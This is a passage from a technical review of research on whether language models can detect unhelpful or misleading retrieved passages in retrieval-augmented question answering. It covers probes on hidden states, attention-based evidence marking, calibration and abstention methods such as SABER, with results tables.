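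| Llama-3.1-8B, selected | 85.7 | 82.8 | 94.9 | 81.4 | 93.3 | 62.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, all 20 | 86.2 | 85.3 | 94.5 | 80.7 | 96.0 | 70.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, selected | 85.0 | 86.2 | 94.1 | 78.7 | 96.0 | 72.8 |

A model that rejected every passage would have kept about 100% of these answers, but selecting passages prevented almost none of the losses. On 2WikiQA, Llama still lost more than a third of its right answers. These figures are the benchmark's best evidence on negative awareness, and they show much worse performance than the F1 scores do. Zhang and colleagues found that every method selected too many passages when none was useful, especially listwise prompts, which had the best F1 scores.

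Judging passages one at a time sometimes protected more right answers but reduced the benefit of retrieval. On 2WikiQA, pointwise prompts with a draft let Qwen3-8B keep 78.3% of its right answers, up from 70.6% with all 20 passages, but its accuracy on questions it couldn't answer from memory fell from 23.7% to 17.4%. It seems to have rejected more of both the helpful and harmful passages, as some models did under a sceptical prompt.

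*Predicting Retrieval Utility and Answer Quality in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Tian, Ganguly and Macdonald, 2026) gives an example in which a model would have to make several judgements to recognise a harmful passage. The question is who has won the most NBA MVP awards. Without retrieval, the model correctly answered Kareem Abdul-Jabbar. The retrieved passage describes a player who won the award "a record six times" but doesn't name him, and with this passage the model answered incorrectly. To identify the passage as harmful, the model would have to detect that the name was missing, judge that its own answer was reliable and predict that the passage would lead it to a wrong one.

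Tian and colleagues predict how much the retrieved passages will raise or lower the quality of the model's answer, with harm as a negative number, rather than asking the model to judge the passages. With two passages in the prompt, the best single signal from the search engine had a rank correlation of only 0.20 with this change. The best correlation with the quality of the final answer was 0.30. Combining several kinds of signals gave better predictions. *Uncertainty Quantification in Retrieval Augmented Question Answering* (2025) also avoids asking the model, by training a small separate model on records of how well the main model answered with each passage. *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs* proposes a metric for search results that adds points for helpful passages and subtracts points for distracting ones.

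### Judging usefulness in general

SpecUBench also tested whether models answer best with the passages they selected themselves, by giving each model's selection to the others. On 2WikiQA, Llama-3.1-8B scored 36.4% with its own selection and 41.3% with Qwen3-32B's. The differences were smaller on the other datasets, at 1.7 points on HotpotQA and 0.7 on TriviaQA. Sometimes a model did better with its own selection. On Natural Questions, for example, Qwen3-8B scored 58.6% with its own selection and 58.0% with those of the two larger models.

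If models were good at judging which passages help them, each should usually do best with the passages it selected. Zhang and colleagues conclude in *Beyond Relevance* that models' judgements mostly capture how useful a passage is in general. They call this LLM-agnostic utility and note that it transfers better between models but may not maximise any one model's performance.

However, the borrowing result doesn't rule out that Llama has some self-knowledge about which passages will help it. Qwen3-32B may read the passages more accurately, and that could outweigh Llama's self-knowledge. A more direct test would check whether Llama's selections match Llama's labels better than they match Qwen's labels.

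Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, made this kind of comparison for other behaviours. One was how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user pushes back, which resembles what harmful context does. They tested 12 model setups, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, on nine evaluations. Each model saw the exact test questions and predicted how often it would behave in a certain way. They scored the predictions by their correlation with what the model actually did:

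| Whose behaviour the predictions described | Correlation with the tested model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's own | 0.24 |
| That of capable AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models', as predicted by those models | 0.35 |

Asking a model about itself gave no better predictions than asking it about AI agents in general. Its predictions fitted its own behaviour only 0.02 better than they fitted other models' behaviour. The frontier models were better at predicting how AI assistants behave, but not at identifying which tendencies were their own. Given only a description of the pushback test, Llama-3.3-70B wrongly predicted for every subject that it would never give up a correct answer.

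None of these evaluations involved retrieved passages, so a model might still do better at identifying the passages it needs. Researchers could apply the same control to SpecUBench by asking a model which passages would help language models in general, then comparing that selection with the one it makes for itself. If the selection for itself doesn't match the model's own labels any better, then asking the model about itself added no information.

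## Whether internal states carry a signal the model does not state

When researchers ask models whether a passage will help, the models answer yes too often. The models' hidden states may contain information that their replies omit, so some researchers train probes on those states instead. Probes separate good passages from bad ones much better than the models' replies do. Whether the models can therefore tell which passages are bad depends on what the probes detect and whether the models use it.

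### How to build a probe

Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Knowledge Checking in Retrieval-augmented Generation*, built probes for Mistral-7B, a small open model. One of their example questions asks what year Albert Einstein won the Nobel Prize in Physics. A passage about his birth in Ulm and his later move to the United States is on the right subject but lacks the answer. A probe that detects such passages takes five steps to build:

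1. Collect labelled prompts. Some pair a question with a passage that answers it (positive), and others pair it with a passage that doesn't (negative). Zeng and colleagues used 100 of each for training.
2. Run the model on each prompt and record the final layer's hidden state at the last token. For Mistral-7B, this is a list of 4,096 numbers. The model has now read the whole prompt but written nothing.
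3. Reduce the dimension. Subtract each negative list from a positive one, flip the sign of every other difference, and find the two directions in which the differences vary most (principal component analysis, or PCA). Each prompt becomes a point *x* in a plane.
4. Fit a classifier. Logistic regression finds the line that best separates the two classes, and gives each point a probability of being positive:

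$$p(\text{positive} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}$$

Here *w* and *b* are the fitted numbers that place the line.

5. Test the classifier on prompts that played no part in the training.

A second version of the probe replaces steps 3 and 4 with a small neural network, which learns to place positive examples close together and negative ones away from them.

### Four tasks for the probes

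Zeng and colleagues trained probes for four tasks. The first was to distinguish questions that most models can answer from memory (1,514) from questions that most can't (1,271). The next two used 10,000 Google queries, each with a passage that answers it and a top-ranked passage that doesn't. One covered the 8,081 queries that Mistral-7B couldn't answer from memory, and the other the 1,919 that it could. The last used 1,146 questions that Mistral-7B could answer, each with a passage that agrees with the right answer and a ChatGPT-written one that contradicts it.

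The table gives accuracy in percent. Guessing would score about 50% on every task:

| Method | Does the model know the answer? | Does the passage help? (answer unknown) | Does the passage help? (answer known) | Does the passage agree with memory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking directly | 47 | 55 | 56 | 50 |
| Asking, with examples | 54 | 55 | 55 | 42 |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | 49 | 68 | 68 | 41 |
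| Lowest token probability | 69 | 62 | 60 | 50 |
| Probe with PCA | 75 | 79 | 81 | 91 |
| Probe with a network | 78 | 81 | 85 | 95 |

On questions that Mistral-7B could already answer, it labeled 99% of the helpful passages as helpful. Its accuracy was 56%, which means that it also labeled about 87% of the unhelpful passages as helpful. On the contradiction task, it labeled about 99% of both the agreeing and the contradicting passages as agreeing with its beliefs. Probes on Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B gave similar results.

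The comparison favours the probes, however, because their boundary came from about 200 labelled examples, while the direct prompt had none. A model that nearly always answers "yes" might still give "yes" a higher probability for better passages, which a tuned cut-off on that probability could reveal. The study's probability methods did use tuned cut-offs, but they applied them to the model's confidence in its answer to the question. For the contradiction task, the direct prompt also left out the question, which the probe's prompt included.

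A later study, *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026), suggests that a gap remains between asking a model and reading its hidden states, even with a fairer measure. It tested whether a model can detect answers that the retrieved text doesn't support. The measure was AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing). AUROC needs no cut-off, so a bias towards yes doesn't lower the score if the model replies on a scale rather than with just yes or no. In all four models tested, asking the model scored at least 0.166 lower than reading its hidden states.

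A footnote in the study defines helpfulness as relevance to the question, so the labels in the two "helps" tasks don't record whether a passage changed the model's answer.

Zeng and colleagues did test whether the probes improve answers. Their system retrieved ten passages, discarded those that the probes classed as irrelevant, and also discarded contradictory ones if the model seemed to know the answer. It then used the best two that remained. For some questions that Mistral-7B could answer, the researchers planted misleading passages in the store. The table gives the percentage of right answers:

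| | Google queries, planted | Google queries, other | PopQA, planted | PopQA, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 97.2 | 20.1 | 98.0 | 15.6 |
| No filter | 29.0 | 24.4 | 56.0 | 48.6 |
| Filter by asking directly | 30.1 | 24.3 | 54.1 | 46.3 |
| Filter with the network probe | 72.5 | 32.4 | 72.6 | 57.6 |

The probes corrected many of the wrong answers that the planted passages had caused, and also improved accuracy on the other questions. But even with the probes, the system scored about 25 points lower with planted passages than with no retrieval.

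### SelfElicit: finding evidence through attention

*SELFELICIT* (Liu, Amjad and colleagues, 2025) used attention instead of a trained probe. Attention weights determine how much the model draws on each earlier token as it computes the next one. In six open models, the deeper layers gave much more attention to the sentences containing the evidence than to the rest of the context, even when the model answered wrongly.

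The method, SelfElicit, has the model generate one token and then scores each sentence *s* by its average attention:

$$e_s = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{L}|} \sum_{\ell \in \mathcal{L}} \frac{1}{|s|} \sum_{j \in s} a_j^{(\ell)}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the deeper half of the layers, |*s*| is the number of tokens in the sentence, and $a_j^{(\ell)}$ is the attention that layer *ℓ* gives to token *j*. The method puts markers around each sentence that scores at least half as much as the top sentence. The model then answers again, with an instruction to read the marked sentences carefully. In one case, the marked text included the overlooked sentence "Norwood is a suburb of Adelaide", and the model correctly answered "Adelaide".

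Across four datasets, SelfElicit improved the six models' results by 5.0% to 11.7%. On HotpotQA, Llama-3.1-8B's score rose from 58.9% to 68.5%. Asking the model to copy out the evidence first gave 66.3%, so on this dataset the model could state most of what its attention revealed. But asking took about six times as long. On a set of news questions, it also lowered the score from 64.3% to 62.8%, while SelfElicit raised it to 66.9%.

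SelfElicit can't detect bad context, because the highest-scoring sentence always passes the cut-off. Given only the biography of Noel Black, it would still mark at least one sentence as important. The attention scores show which sentences the model treats as evidence, and a misleading sentence may also score highly.

### What misleading passages do to the hidden states

Yeh and Li (2026), in *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*, compared hidden states with and without a passage in three newer models of 17 to 80 billion parameters. Random passages shifted the final-layer state a lot, and models tended to abstain when the shift was large. Passages on the question's subject shifted it much less, even distracting ones that lacked the answer.

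The table shows how Gemma3-27B responded to trivia questions that it could answer without retrieval, in percent. The base model is the version before training to follow instructions:

| Model and passage | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, distracting | 79.5 | 15.8 | 4.7 |
| Base, random | 89.4 | 6.8 | 3.8 |
| Instruction-tuned, distracting | 8.5 | 29.7 | 61.8 |
| Instruction-tuned, random | 1.7 | 0.7 | 97.6 |

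Yeh and Li interpret the large shift as a sign that models internally recognise useless context. But the shift may simply reflect that the model is about to decline. The final-layer state at the last token determines the first word of the reply, so it has to differ between a model about to answer and one about to decline. In the base model, which rarely declined, the shift mostly disappeared.

The size of the shift is therefore a poor predictor of harm. Random passages caused the largest shifts but almost no wrong answers in the tuned model, while distracting passages caused smaller shifts and many more wrong answers. Small shifts can still be informative, since Zeng and colleagues' probes detected distracting passages about 80% of the time.

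### From a readable signal to knowledge

The argument that a successful probe shows knowledge has four premises:

1. From hidden states alone, a classifier can tell whether a new passage is bad.
2. It can do so only if the hidden states carry information about whether the passage is bad.
3. The model produced those states, so the model has worked out that the passage is bad.
4. The model uses this information when it answers, and a system that works something out and acts on it knows it.

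The experiments support the first premise for relevance and for contradiction. Supporting the other premises takes more than high probe accuracy. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a survey of the method, warns that it is unclear what a probe's success shows. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four requirements for a belief-like state, each a matter of degree: it should be accurate, stay coherent across rewordings and logical combinations, work the same way across topics, and be used by the model.

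**Surface cues.** A probe can succeed by detecting something that merely accompanies bad passages in its training data. Herrmann and Levinstein describe probes that seemed to detect whether a model took a sentence to be true. These probes scored over 80% on common facts, but only 40% to 60% once the test included negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France".

The contradiction task may have a similar flaw, because ChatGPT wrote all the contradictory passages. Some results suggest that these passages differed from the others in more than their facts. When the prompt included examples, Mistral-7B rejected about 21% of the passages that agreed with the right answer and only 5% of those that contradicted it. It was also more confident in its answers after reading the contradictory passages. In the filtering test, the planted passages stayed whole while the Wikipedia text came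 in 100-word pieces, so length was another possible cue.

Two findings suggest that probes detect more than surface wording. First, probes on the earliest layers did poorly, which suggests that simple word cues aren't enough, although a difference in style might also appear only in later layers. Second, some probes work on data from other sources. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) trained probes on single statements to detect conflict with a model's memory. For three models, accuracy was 97% to 98% on the same kind of data and 80% to 89% on three other datasets.

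Probes transfer poorly to tasks that differ more from the ones they were trained on. Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025), in *That's Deprecated!*, trained probes to detect whether Llama 3 models were relying on memory or on the prompt. They trained the probes on questions about capitals and Olympic winners, then tested them on a task where the model wrote code after a notice that a function was out of date. Accuracy stayed near 50% in most layers, with a peak of 80.65% in the 8B model. Laraspata, Castellano and Vessio (2026), in *Analyzing the Correlation Between Hallucinations and Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models*, found that probes trained to detect knowledge conflicts were about 80% accurate at that task but close to chance at detecting false answers. The prompt format also differed between the two tasks, so this result doesn't prove that the signals for conflicts and false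 answers are unrelated.

Even a probe that detects conflict perfectly doesn't detect harm, because helpful passages usually cause conflict too, by contradicting a wrong answer from the model instead of a right one. The paragraph about Lazar Ristovski contradicted GPT-3's memory just as the one about Noel Black did. In Zeng and colleagues' test, conflict always meant that the passage was wrong, because they kept only questions that Mistral-7B could answer. They acknowledge that the model's own signals may not be enough when it doesn't know the answer.

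Researchers have used the same kind of signal for opposite purposes, depending on whether they chose to trust the retrieved passage. Zeng and colleagues discard conflicting passages, while the system in *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* marks conflicting statements and trains the model to pay more attention to them. The signal helps in both systems. In the second, a good probe raised the model's score for following the context from 61.7% to 74.4% on one dataset, while a random probe lowered it to 60.3%.

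A probe can also pick up information that any capable model could extract from the text. Rathmayr and colleagues detect unsupported answers from the hidden states of a separate model that reads the context, the question and the answer. The model that wrote the answer isn't involved, so the probe's success shows nothing about what that model's hidden states encoded. A separate model can assess the relevance of retrieved context from the text in the same way.

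Conflict with memory, by contrast, depends on what the particular model has memorized. But most models have memorized the same widely known facts. A stronger test would use questions that two models answer differently without retrieved context, and check whether each model's probe detects conflict with that model's own answer.

**Whether the model uses the signal.** *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses the philosopher Harding's criterion that a system represents something only if it uses the information for its task. Results from Mistral-7B cast doubt on whether it meets this criterion. Its hidden states separated contradictory passages with over 90% accuracy, yet planted passages lowered its score on PopQA from 98% to 56%. If its hidden states also distinguished the planted passages, the model often failed to use that information.

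Changing the hidden states gives more direct evidence. Zhao, Devoto and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering*, first showed that probes detect conflict best in the middle layers. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of many features, only a few of them active at once. They picked the features that best predicted whether the model would follow its memory or the passage, and edited the hidden state **h**:

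$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\left(-g(\mathbf{z}^-) + g(\mathbf{z}^+)\right)$$

Here **z**⁻ holds the features to remove, **z**⁺ those to add, *g* turns them back into a hidden state, and *α* sets the strength. On questions whose passages contained a swapped answer, steering towards memory raised the share of remembered answers from 26.6% to 47.5% for Llama-3-8B. Steering towards the passage raised the share of swapped answers from 42.7% to 77.7%.

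The edited features therefore affect which source the model follows. But Zhao and colleagues picked them because they predict that choice, not because they detect conflict, so the experiment doesn't show that the conflict signal causes the choice. The signal faded when they steered the model towards its memory and grew when they steered it towards the passage. If the signal worked as a warning against the passage, we would expect the reverse, although the edits may have changed it only as a side effect.

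Features that predict which answer the model chooses don't always affect that choice much. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) steered one feature at a time in Gemma-2-9B. Most features had weak effects, and steering some single features worked better than steering the whole set. In one layer, the most effective feature ranked fairly low on correlation. Steering counted as successful when the model switched from its remembered answer to the planted one, so the method makes models less resistant to false passages.

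The best evidence that models use such a signal comes from work on truth in general. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) moved a premise's hidden state along the direction their probes associated with truth, to see whether a related hypothesis moved too. Their results suggest that models do use this direction when they draw inferences from context. However, the probes' output often changed in response to context that should have made no difference, which counts against the coherence of these truth judgments.

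None of these interventions targets harm itself. To do that, researchers would need to train a probe on passages labelled by their effect on the model's own answers, as in SpecUBench but with a separate class for harmful passages. They could then strengthen only the signal the probe finds and check whether the model rejects more harmful passages while still using the helpful ones. An edit of the same size in a random direction would be the control.

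The signal may also be more visible in the model's output than the probe results suggest. For the related task of detecting a model's false answers, *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports that output confidence roughly matched or beat probes in every model above 410 million parameters. SABER, which also reads hidden states, concerns the model's own answers too. For relevance, however, Zeng and colleagues' probes beat output confidence by about 20 points, so a probe's advantage depends on what it has to detect.

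## Whether a model knows if its own answer is right

A retrieved passage is harmful when the model's closed-book answer is right and its open-book answer is wrong. To recognise a harmful passage, the model therefore has to judge both answers, and a signal about only one of them isn't enough.

### Combining the two judgements

Suppose a model's closed-book answer has a 0.7 chance of being right and its open-book answer a 0.4 chance. With *C* for a right closed-book answer and *O* for a right open-book answer,

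$$P(\text{harm}) = P(C) - P(C \text{ and } O)$$

The chance that both answers are right is at most 0.4, the smaller of the two chances, and at least 0.7 + 0.4 − 1 = 0.1. The chance of harm is therefore between 0.3 and 0.6. If the two answers are right or wrong independently, it is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42.

| | Most overlap | Independent | Least overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
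| Only closed-book right (harm) | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Only open-book right (help) | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Both wrong | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.00 |

Even with two perfectly calibrated estimates, the model couldn't tell whether the probability of harm is above 0.5. It could still choose the better answer, because the probability of harm is 0.3 higher than the probability of help in every column. The overlap matters when someone needs to know whether the passage caused harm, for example to decide whether to delete it from the store.

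Treating a model's closed-book and open-book correctness as independent is a poor assumption in practice. *Trust or Abstain?* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recorded closed-book and open-book answers for several sets of questions, many with deliberately misleading passages. On trivia questions, Llama-3.1-8B was right 71.7% of the time closed-book and 49.3% open-book. If the two were independent, the model would be right closed-book but wrong open-book on 36% of questions. The actual rate of this harm was 32.7%. On ConflictBank, a set of synthetic factual conflicts, the model was right 21.8% of the time closed-book and 67.0% open-book. The harm rate would be 7% under independence, but it was 14.1%.

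Comparing the two answers removes much of this uncertainty. If they are the same, the passage did no harm. If they differ and the question has only one right answer, the chance of harm is the chance that the closed-book answer is right. The estimates of 0.7 and 0.4 then have to change, because the chances that two different answers are right can't add up to more than 1.

The model can also abstain. *Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham Van and Tran, 2026) works out when it should, assuming a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −1 and an abstention scores 0. An answer with probability *q* of being right has an expected score of *q* − (1 − *q*) = 2*q* − 1, which is positive only if *q* is above 1/2. If the closed-book answer has a 0.7 chance of being right and the answer using retrieved context has a 0.4 chance, the model should give the closed-book answer. If the chances are 0.4 and 0.3, it should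 abstain. The rule needs calibrated probabilities, because a correct ranking of the answers doesn't show whether the better one has more than a 1/2 chance of being right.

### Confidence in the open-book answer

The easiest signal to obtain is the model's confidence in the answer it has just written. Tian and colleagues, who predict how much retrieval changes an answer's quality, tested this signal with Llama-3-8B on 3,610 Google queries. They measured confidence by the probability the model assigned to the tokens of its answer. With two retrieved passages, confidence had a rank correlation of 0.26 to 0.30 with the quality of the answer, but only about 0.14 with the change in quality caused by retrieval.

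Combining this signal with others, such as the relevance and readability of the passages, raised the best correlations to 0.40 for answer quality and 0.26 for the change. The change is harder to predict because it also depends on the answer the model would give from memory, and none of the signals measured the model's confidence in that answer. These correlations don't measure calibration, since predictions that are all far too high can still rank the questions correctly.

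In *When Evidence Conflicts*, Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026) measured calibration on 920 yes-or-no health questions, each with one web page that supports the right answer and one that contradicts it. Six open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters answered each question under five conditions. They defined confidence as the probability a model gave its chosen word when the only options were "YES" and "NO".

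Their main measure, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts answers into ten bands by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{10} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here |*B*ₘ| is the number of answers in band *m*, and *n* is the total. The researchers also report AUROC, here the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one. The table gives averages over the six models:

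| Pages in the prompt | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.4% | 0.665 | 0.151 |
| Correct | 91.6% | 0.813 | 0.057 |
| Incorrect | 42.5% | 0.477 | 0.456 |
| Correct, then incorrect | 82.5% | 0.754 | 0.084 |
| Incorrect, then correct | 71.4% | 0.654 | 0.168 |

Accuracy fell by 40 points when the models read only the incorrect page, so that page must have changed at least 40% of the answers from right to wrong. In this condition, the models' confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Keeping only the most confident quarter of the answers lowered accuracy by 2.1 points on average.

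The prompt included an instruction to answer from the context, which partly explains this result. A model that followed it could be highly confident about what the page claims without being confident that the claim is true, and the token probabilities don't separate these two kinds of confidence.

Reversing the order of the same two pages changed between 11.4% and 25.2% of answers, depending on the model. All six models did better with the correct page first. The gain was 19.3 points for Phi-4 but only 2.1 points for Qwen3.5-9B, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. Many of the changed answers had high confidence. For example, when asked whether exercise can lower cholesterol, Qwen3-8B answered yes with the correct page first and no with the incorrect page first, and its confidence rounded to 1.000 both times.

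Contradictory evidence doesn't reliably make a model less sure either. Adding the correct page before the incorrect one made four of the six models more certain on average, even though the two pages contradicted each other. In *NOVA* (2026), where models stated their confidence in words, adding contradictory passages to the correct one left average confidence about the same but made calibration much worse.

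A model's calibration can also improve when its accuracy falls. Meditron3-8B, a medical model, was 78.5% accurate with the correct page first and 71.3% accurate with the incorrect page first. Its confidence fell along with its accuracy, and its ECE dropped from 0.048 to 0.022.

Han and colleagues then trained a detector to predict which answers would be confidently wrong, and subtracted its output from the model's confidence. When the system answered only about a quarter of the questions, the combined score raised accuracy over confidence alone by 33.4 points when the model saw only the incorrect page, and by 14.4 points when the incorrect page came first. But they trained a separate detector for each condition, and a working system has no label showing that its only page is incorrect. With such a label, it could answer every yes-or-no question correctly by reversing the page's answer.

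### Refusing questions the model can answer

A model that underrates its own memory may decline a question it could have answered without retrieval. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens. The researchers sorted questions into four groups by how reliably the model answers them without documents: highly known, maybe known, weakly known and unknown. A model answers a highly known question correctly under various prompts, and never answers an unknown one correctly even in repeated sampling. They counted the first two groups as questions the model should answer and the other two as questions it should refuse.

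They estimated confidence in three ways. They asked the model to state it, measured how similar its sampled answers were, or counted how many of 16 sampled answers agreed. The simplest count is

$$\mathrm{Agree}(\bar r) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}[r_i = \bar r]$$

where *r̄* is the most common answer and *m* is 16. If 12 of the 16 answers agree, the confidence is 0.75. They scored each method with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower is better, and a confidence of 0.5 on every question gives 0.25.

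On English questions from RGB, Llama-3.1-8B's agreement-based confidence had a Brier score of 0.127 without documents. Ten irrelevant documents raised the score to 0.192, and replacing one of them with a document that contained the answer lowered it to 0.026. Zhou and colleagues conclude that models are very well calibrated when a helpful document is present. But a model that was right 97% of the time and always fully confident would score 0.03, even though it couldn't identify any of its errors.

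The effect of irrelevant documents also depends on the method. On the English questions, all the methods based on sampled answers scored worse with ten irrelevant documents than with none, while all four methods based on stated confidence scored better. These scores exclude refusals, so the two conditions cover different sets of answers.

Irrelevant documents made Qwen2.5-7B refuse many questions it should have answered, which the researchers call over-refusal. Without documents, it refused none of the Chinese questions it should have answered and got 21.7% of them wrong. With ten irrelevant documents, it refused 35.5% and got 50.0% wrong, leaving only about 15% right. Over-refusal accounts for more than half of the lost right answers, and the rise in wrong answers accounts for the rest. When one of the ten documents was helpful, the model refused none and got 1.3% wrong.

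They then compared versions of Qwen with different training for refusal. R-tuning teaches a model to say "I don't know" to questions it can't answer from memory, and the other versions had documents in their training prompts. The table shows the results with ten irrelevant documents. Overall accuracy counts both right answers and proper refusals, and this Brier score includes refusals:

| Version | Refused when it should answer | Overall accuracy | Brier score |
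|---|---|---|---|
| No refusal training | 35.5% | 29.0% | 0.325 |
| R-tuning | 67.8% | 45.7% | 0.408 |
| Irrelevant documents, refusals allowed | 27.0% | 62.0% | 0.216 |
| Mixed documents, always answer | 0% | 43.0% | 0.189 |

R-tuning raised overall accuracy by nearly 17 points but made calibration worse. The version with the best calibration never refused, and its overall accuracy was 19 points lower than the most accurate version's. A model can therefore get better at either calibration or knowing when to say "I don't know" without getting better at the other.

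Zhou and colleagues also built a refusal rule that uses both of the judgements needed to recognise harm. It looks at the model's uncertainty without documents and at how much the documents change it:

$$\Delta U = U_{\text{open-book}} - U_{\text{closed-book}}$$

The rule uses these two numbers to decide whether the model can rely on its memory, and allows refusal only if the answer seems unknown. For the version trained with irrelevant documents, this cut refusals of answerable questions from 46.2% under a rule with a single confidence threshold to 17.6%, and raised overall accuracy from 67.3% to 72.9%. However, every document in this test was irrelevant, so a rule that relied too heavily on memory would not have lost accuracy by ignoring helpful ones.

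### When the two answers disagree

A simpler way to use both answers is to abstain whenever they differ. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) tested this with three models of 3.8 to 8 billion parameters. When told to abstain if the context lacked the answer, the models answered at most 1% of questions with no supporting passage. When one false passage supported a planted wrong answer, the context was sufficient, and the models still answered 41.6% of questions, mostly with the planted answer.

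Abstaining when a confident closed-book answer differed from the open-book answer cut the 41.6% to 13.3%. But it also made the models abstain on 49.8% of the questions they had answered correctly with good passages. Like a probe for conflict, this check can't tell helpful passages from harmful ones.

Pham Van and Tran show why measuring the disagreement more carefully doesn't solve this. A common measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, compares the model's next-token probabilities with and without the context. It is symmetric, so swapping the two sets of probabilities leaves it unchanged. It can therefore be equally large whether the context or the model's memory is wrong.

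They tested this on GRACE, a benchmark that keeps each question fixed and changes only the facts in its context. For Llama-3.1-8B, the divergence was somewhat larger with wrong contexts than with right ones. But among wrong contexts, it averaged 0.375 when the model's own answer was right and 0.367 when it was wrong, a difference well within chance. A system needs separate evidence about each answer to decide which one to trust.

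### SABER: a separate estimate for each answer

Zhu and colleagues' system SABER separately estimates whether a model's closed-book and open-book answers are right. To label the data, the researchers ran two Llama and two Qwen models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on 68,872 question-context pairs from five datasets. For each pair, they recorded whether the model was right closed-book and whether it was right open-book. They used about 55,000 pairs for training and 6,886 for the final test.

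SABER leaves the language model unchanged and works in five steps:

1. It gives the model the question alone and records a hidden state, as a sign of what the model can recall.
2. The model writes three lines of reasoning from memory and three from the context. The prompts tell it to assume that the source it is using is correct.
3. The model rereads each line of reasoning with a question about whether it is factually reliable. SABER ignores the reply and averages the hidden states over the reasoning.
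4. Two small neural networks read all these hidden states. One estimates the chance that the closed-book answer is right, and the other the chance that the open-book answer is right.
5. A rule compares both estimates with a threshold of 0.5:

| | Open-book estimate at least 0.5 | Open-book estimate below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book estimate at least 0.5 | Give the answer with the higher estimate | Give the closed-book answer |
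| Closed-book estimate below 0.5 | Give the open-book answer | Abstain |

SABER gives the closed-book answer when the estimates are 0.7 and 0.4. If the system has to answer every question, it gives the answer with the higher estimate instead of abstaining.

The researchers report accuracy and a faithfulness score. The second averages two rates: how often the system is right when only the open-book answer is right, and how often it is right when only the closed-book answer is. These are the cases of helpful and harmful context, so the score amounts to balanced accuracy between them, which BioRAB's awareness scores can't provide. Always trusting one source should score 50%. The table gives accuracy and then the faithfulness score for Llama-3.1-8B, in percent, with no abstentions:

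| Method | ConFiQA | ConflictQA | ConflictBank | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 31.2 / 53.9 | 22.7 / 51.5 | 23.5 / 50.3 | 80.8 / 58.3 | 41.3 / 53.2 |
| Open-book | 57.0 / 58.7 | 46.8 / 53.7 | 69.4 / 50.9 | 57.1 / 52.1 | 46.7 / 52.0 |
| Prompt to assess the document | 53.7 / 61.3 | 47.3 / 62.8 | 29.3 / 22.4 | 65.0 / 64.1 | 50.4 / 60.8 |
| More probable answer | 55.1 / 73.6 | 47.0 / 63.7 | 69.6 / 64.3 | 68.8 / 66.3 | 51.7 / 65.2 |
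| Fine-tuned model (CR-DPO) | 47.9 / 68.6 | 53.8 / 88.2 | 52.3 / 68.0 | 84.2 / 92.3 | 61.2 / 76.4 |
| SABER | 58.4 / 82.5 | 53.5 / 91.0 | 80.2 / 92.5 | 85.2 / 82.6 | 52.1 / 69.2 |

Across all four models and five datasets, SABER had a better faithfulness score than every method that left the model unchanged, and better accuracy in 19 of the 20 combinations. CR-DPO did better than SABER on some datasets with the larger models. Some of these scores come from few questions. On TriviaQA, SABER's rates correspond to 16 of 24 helpful contexts and 70 of 71 harmful ones. The final grading seems to have been more lenient than the labeling, because closed-book answers scored up to 16.7% on questions where every closed-book answer had been labeled wrong.

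Most of the benefit came from the hidden states from the reasoning. Using them instead of the state from the question alone raised the faithfulness score by 13.4 points on average. Signals of the model's familiarity with the subject are therefore less informative than signals from its attempt at an answer.

SABER also abstained more accurately than prompts that invited the models to say "I don't know". The score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones:

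| | Score | Questions answered | Wrong among answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, best prompt | 25.4 | 59.8% | 28.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SABER | 43.9 | 65.0% | 16.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, best prompt | 7.6 | 73.0% | 44.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, SABER | 39.6 | 60.0% | 17.0% |

The prompts had no training examples from these datasets, while SABER had tens of thousands, so part of the gap comes from its labeled training data. As with other probes, the success of the two small networks doesn't show that the language model uses this information when it answers.

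None of these measures tests calibration, but the published results allow a check. Zhu and colleagues repeated the abstention test with thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95. Raising the threshold by one step removes only the answers whose estimates fall between the two thresholds, so the change in the results shows how many of those answers were right. For Llama-3.1-8B, this calculation gives:

| SABER's estimate for the answer | Actually right (approximate) |
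|---|---|
| 0.05–0.10 | 18% |
| 0.25–0.30 | 30% |
| 0.50–0.55 | 54% |
| 0.70–0.75 | 66% |
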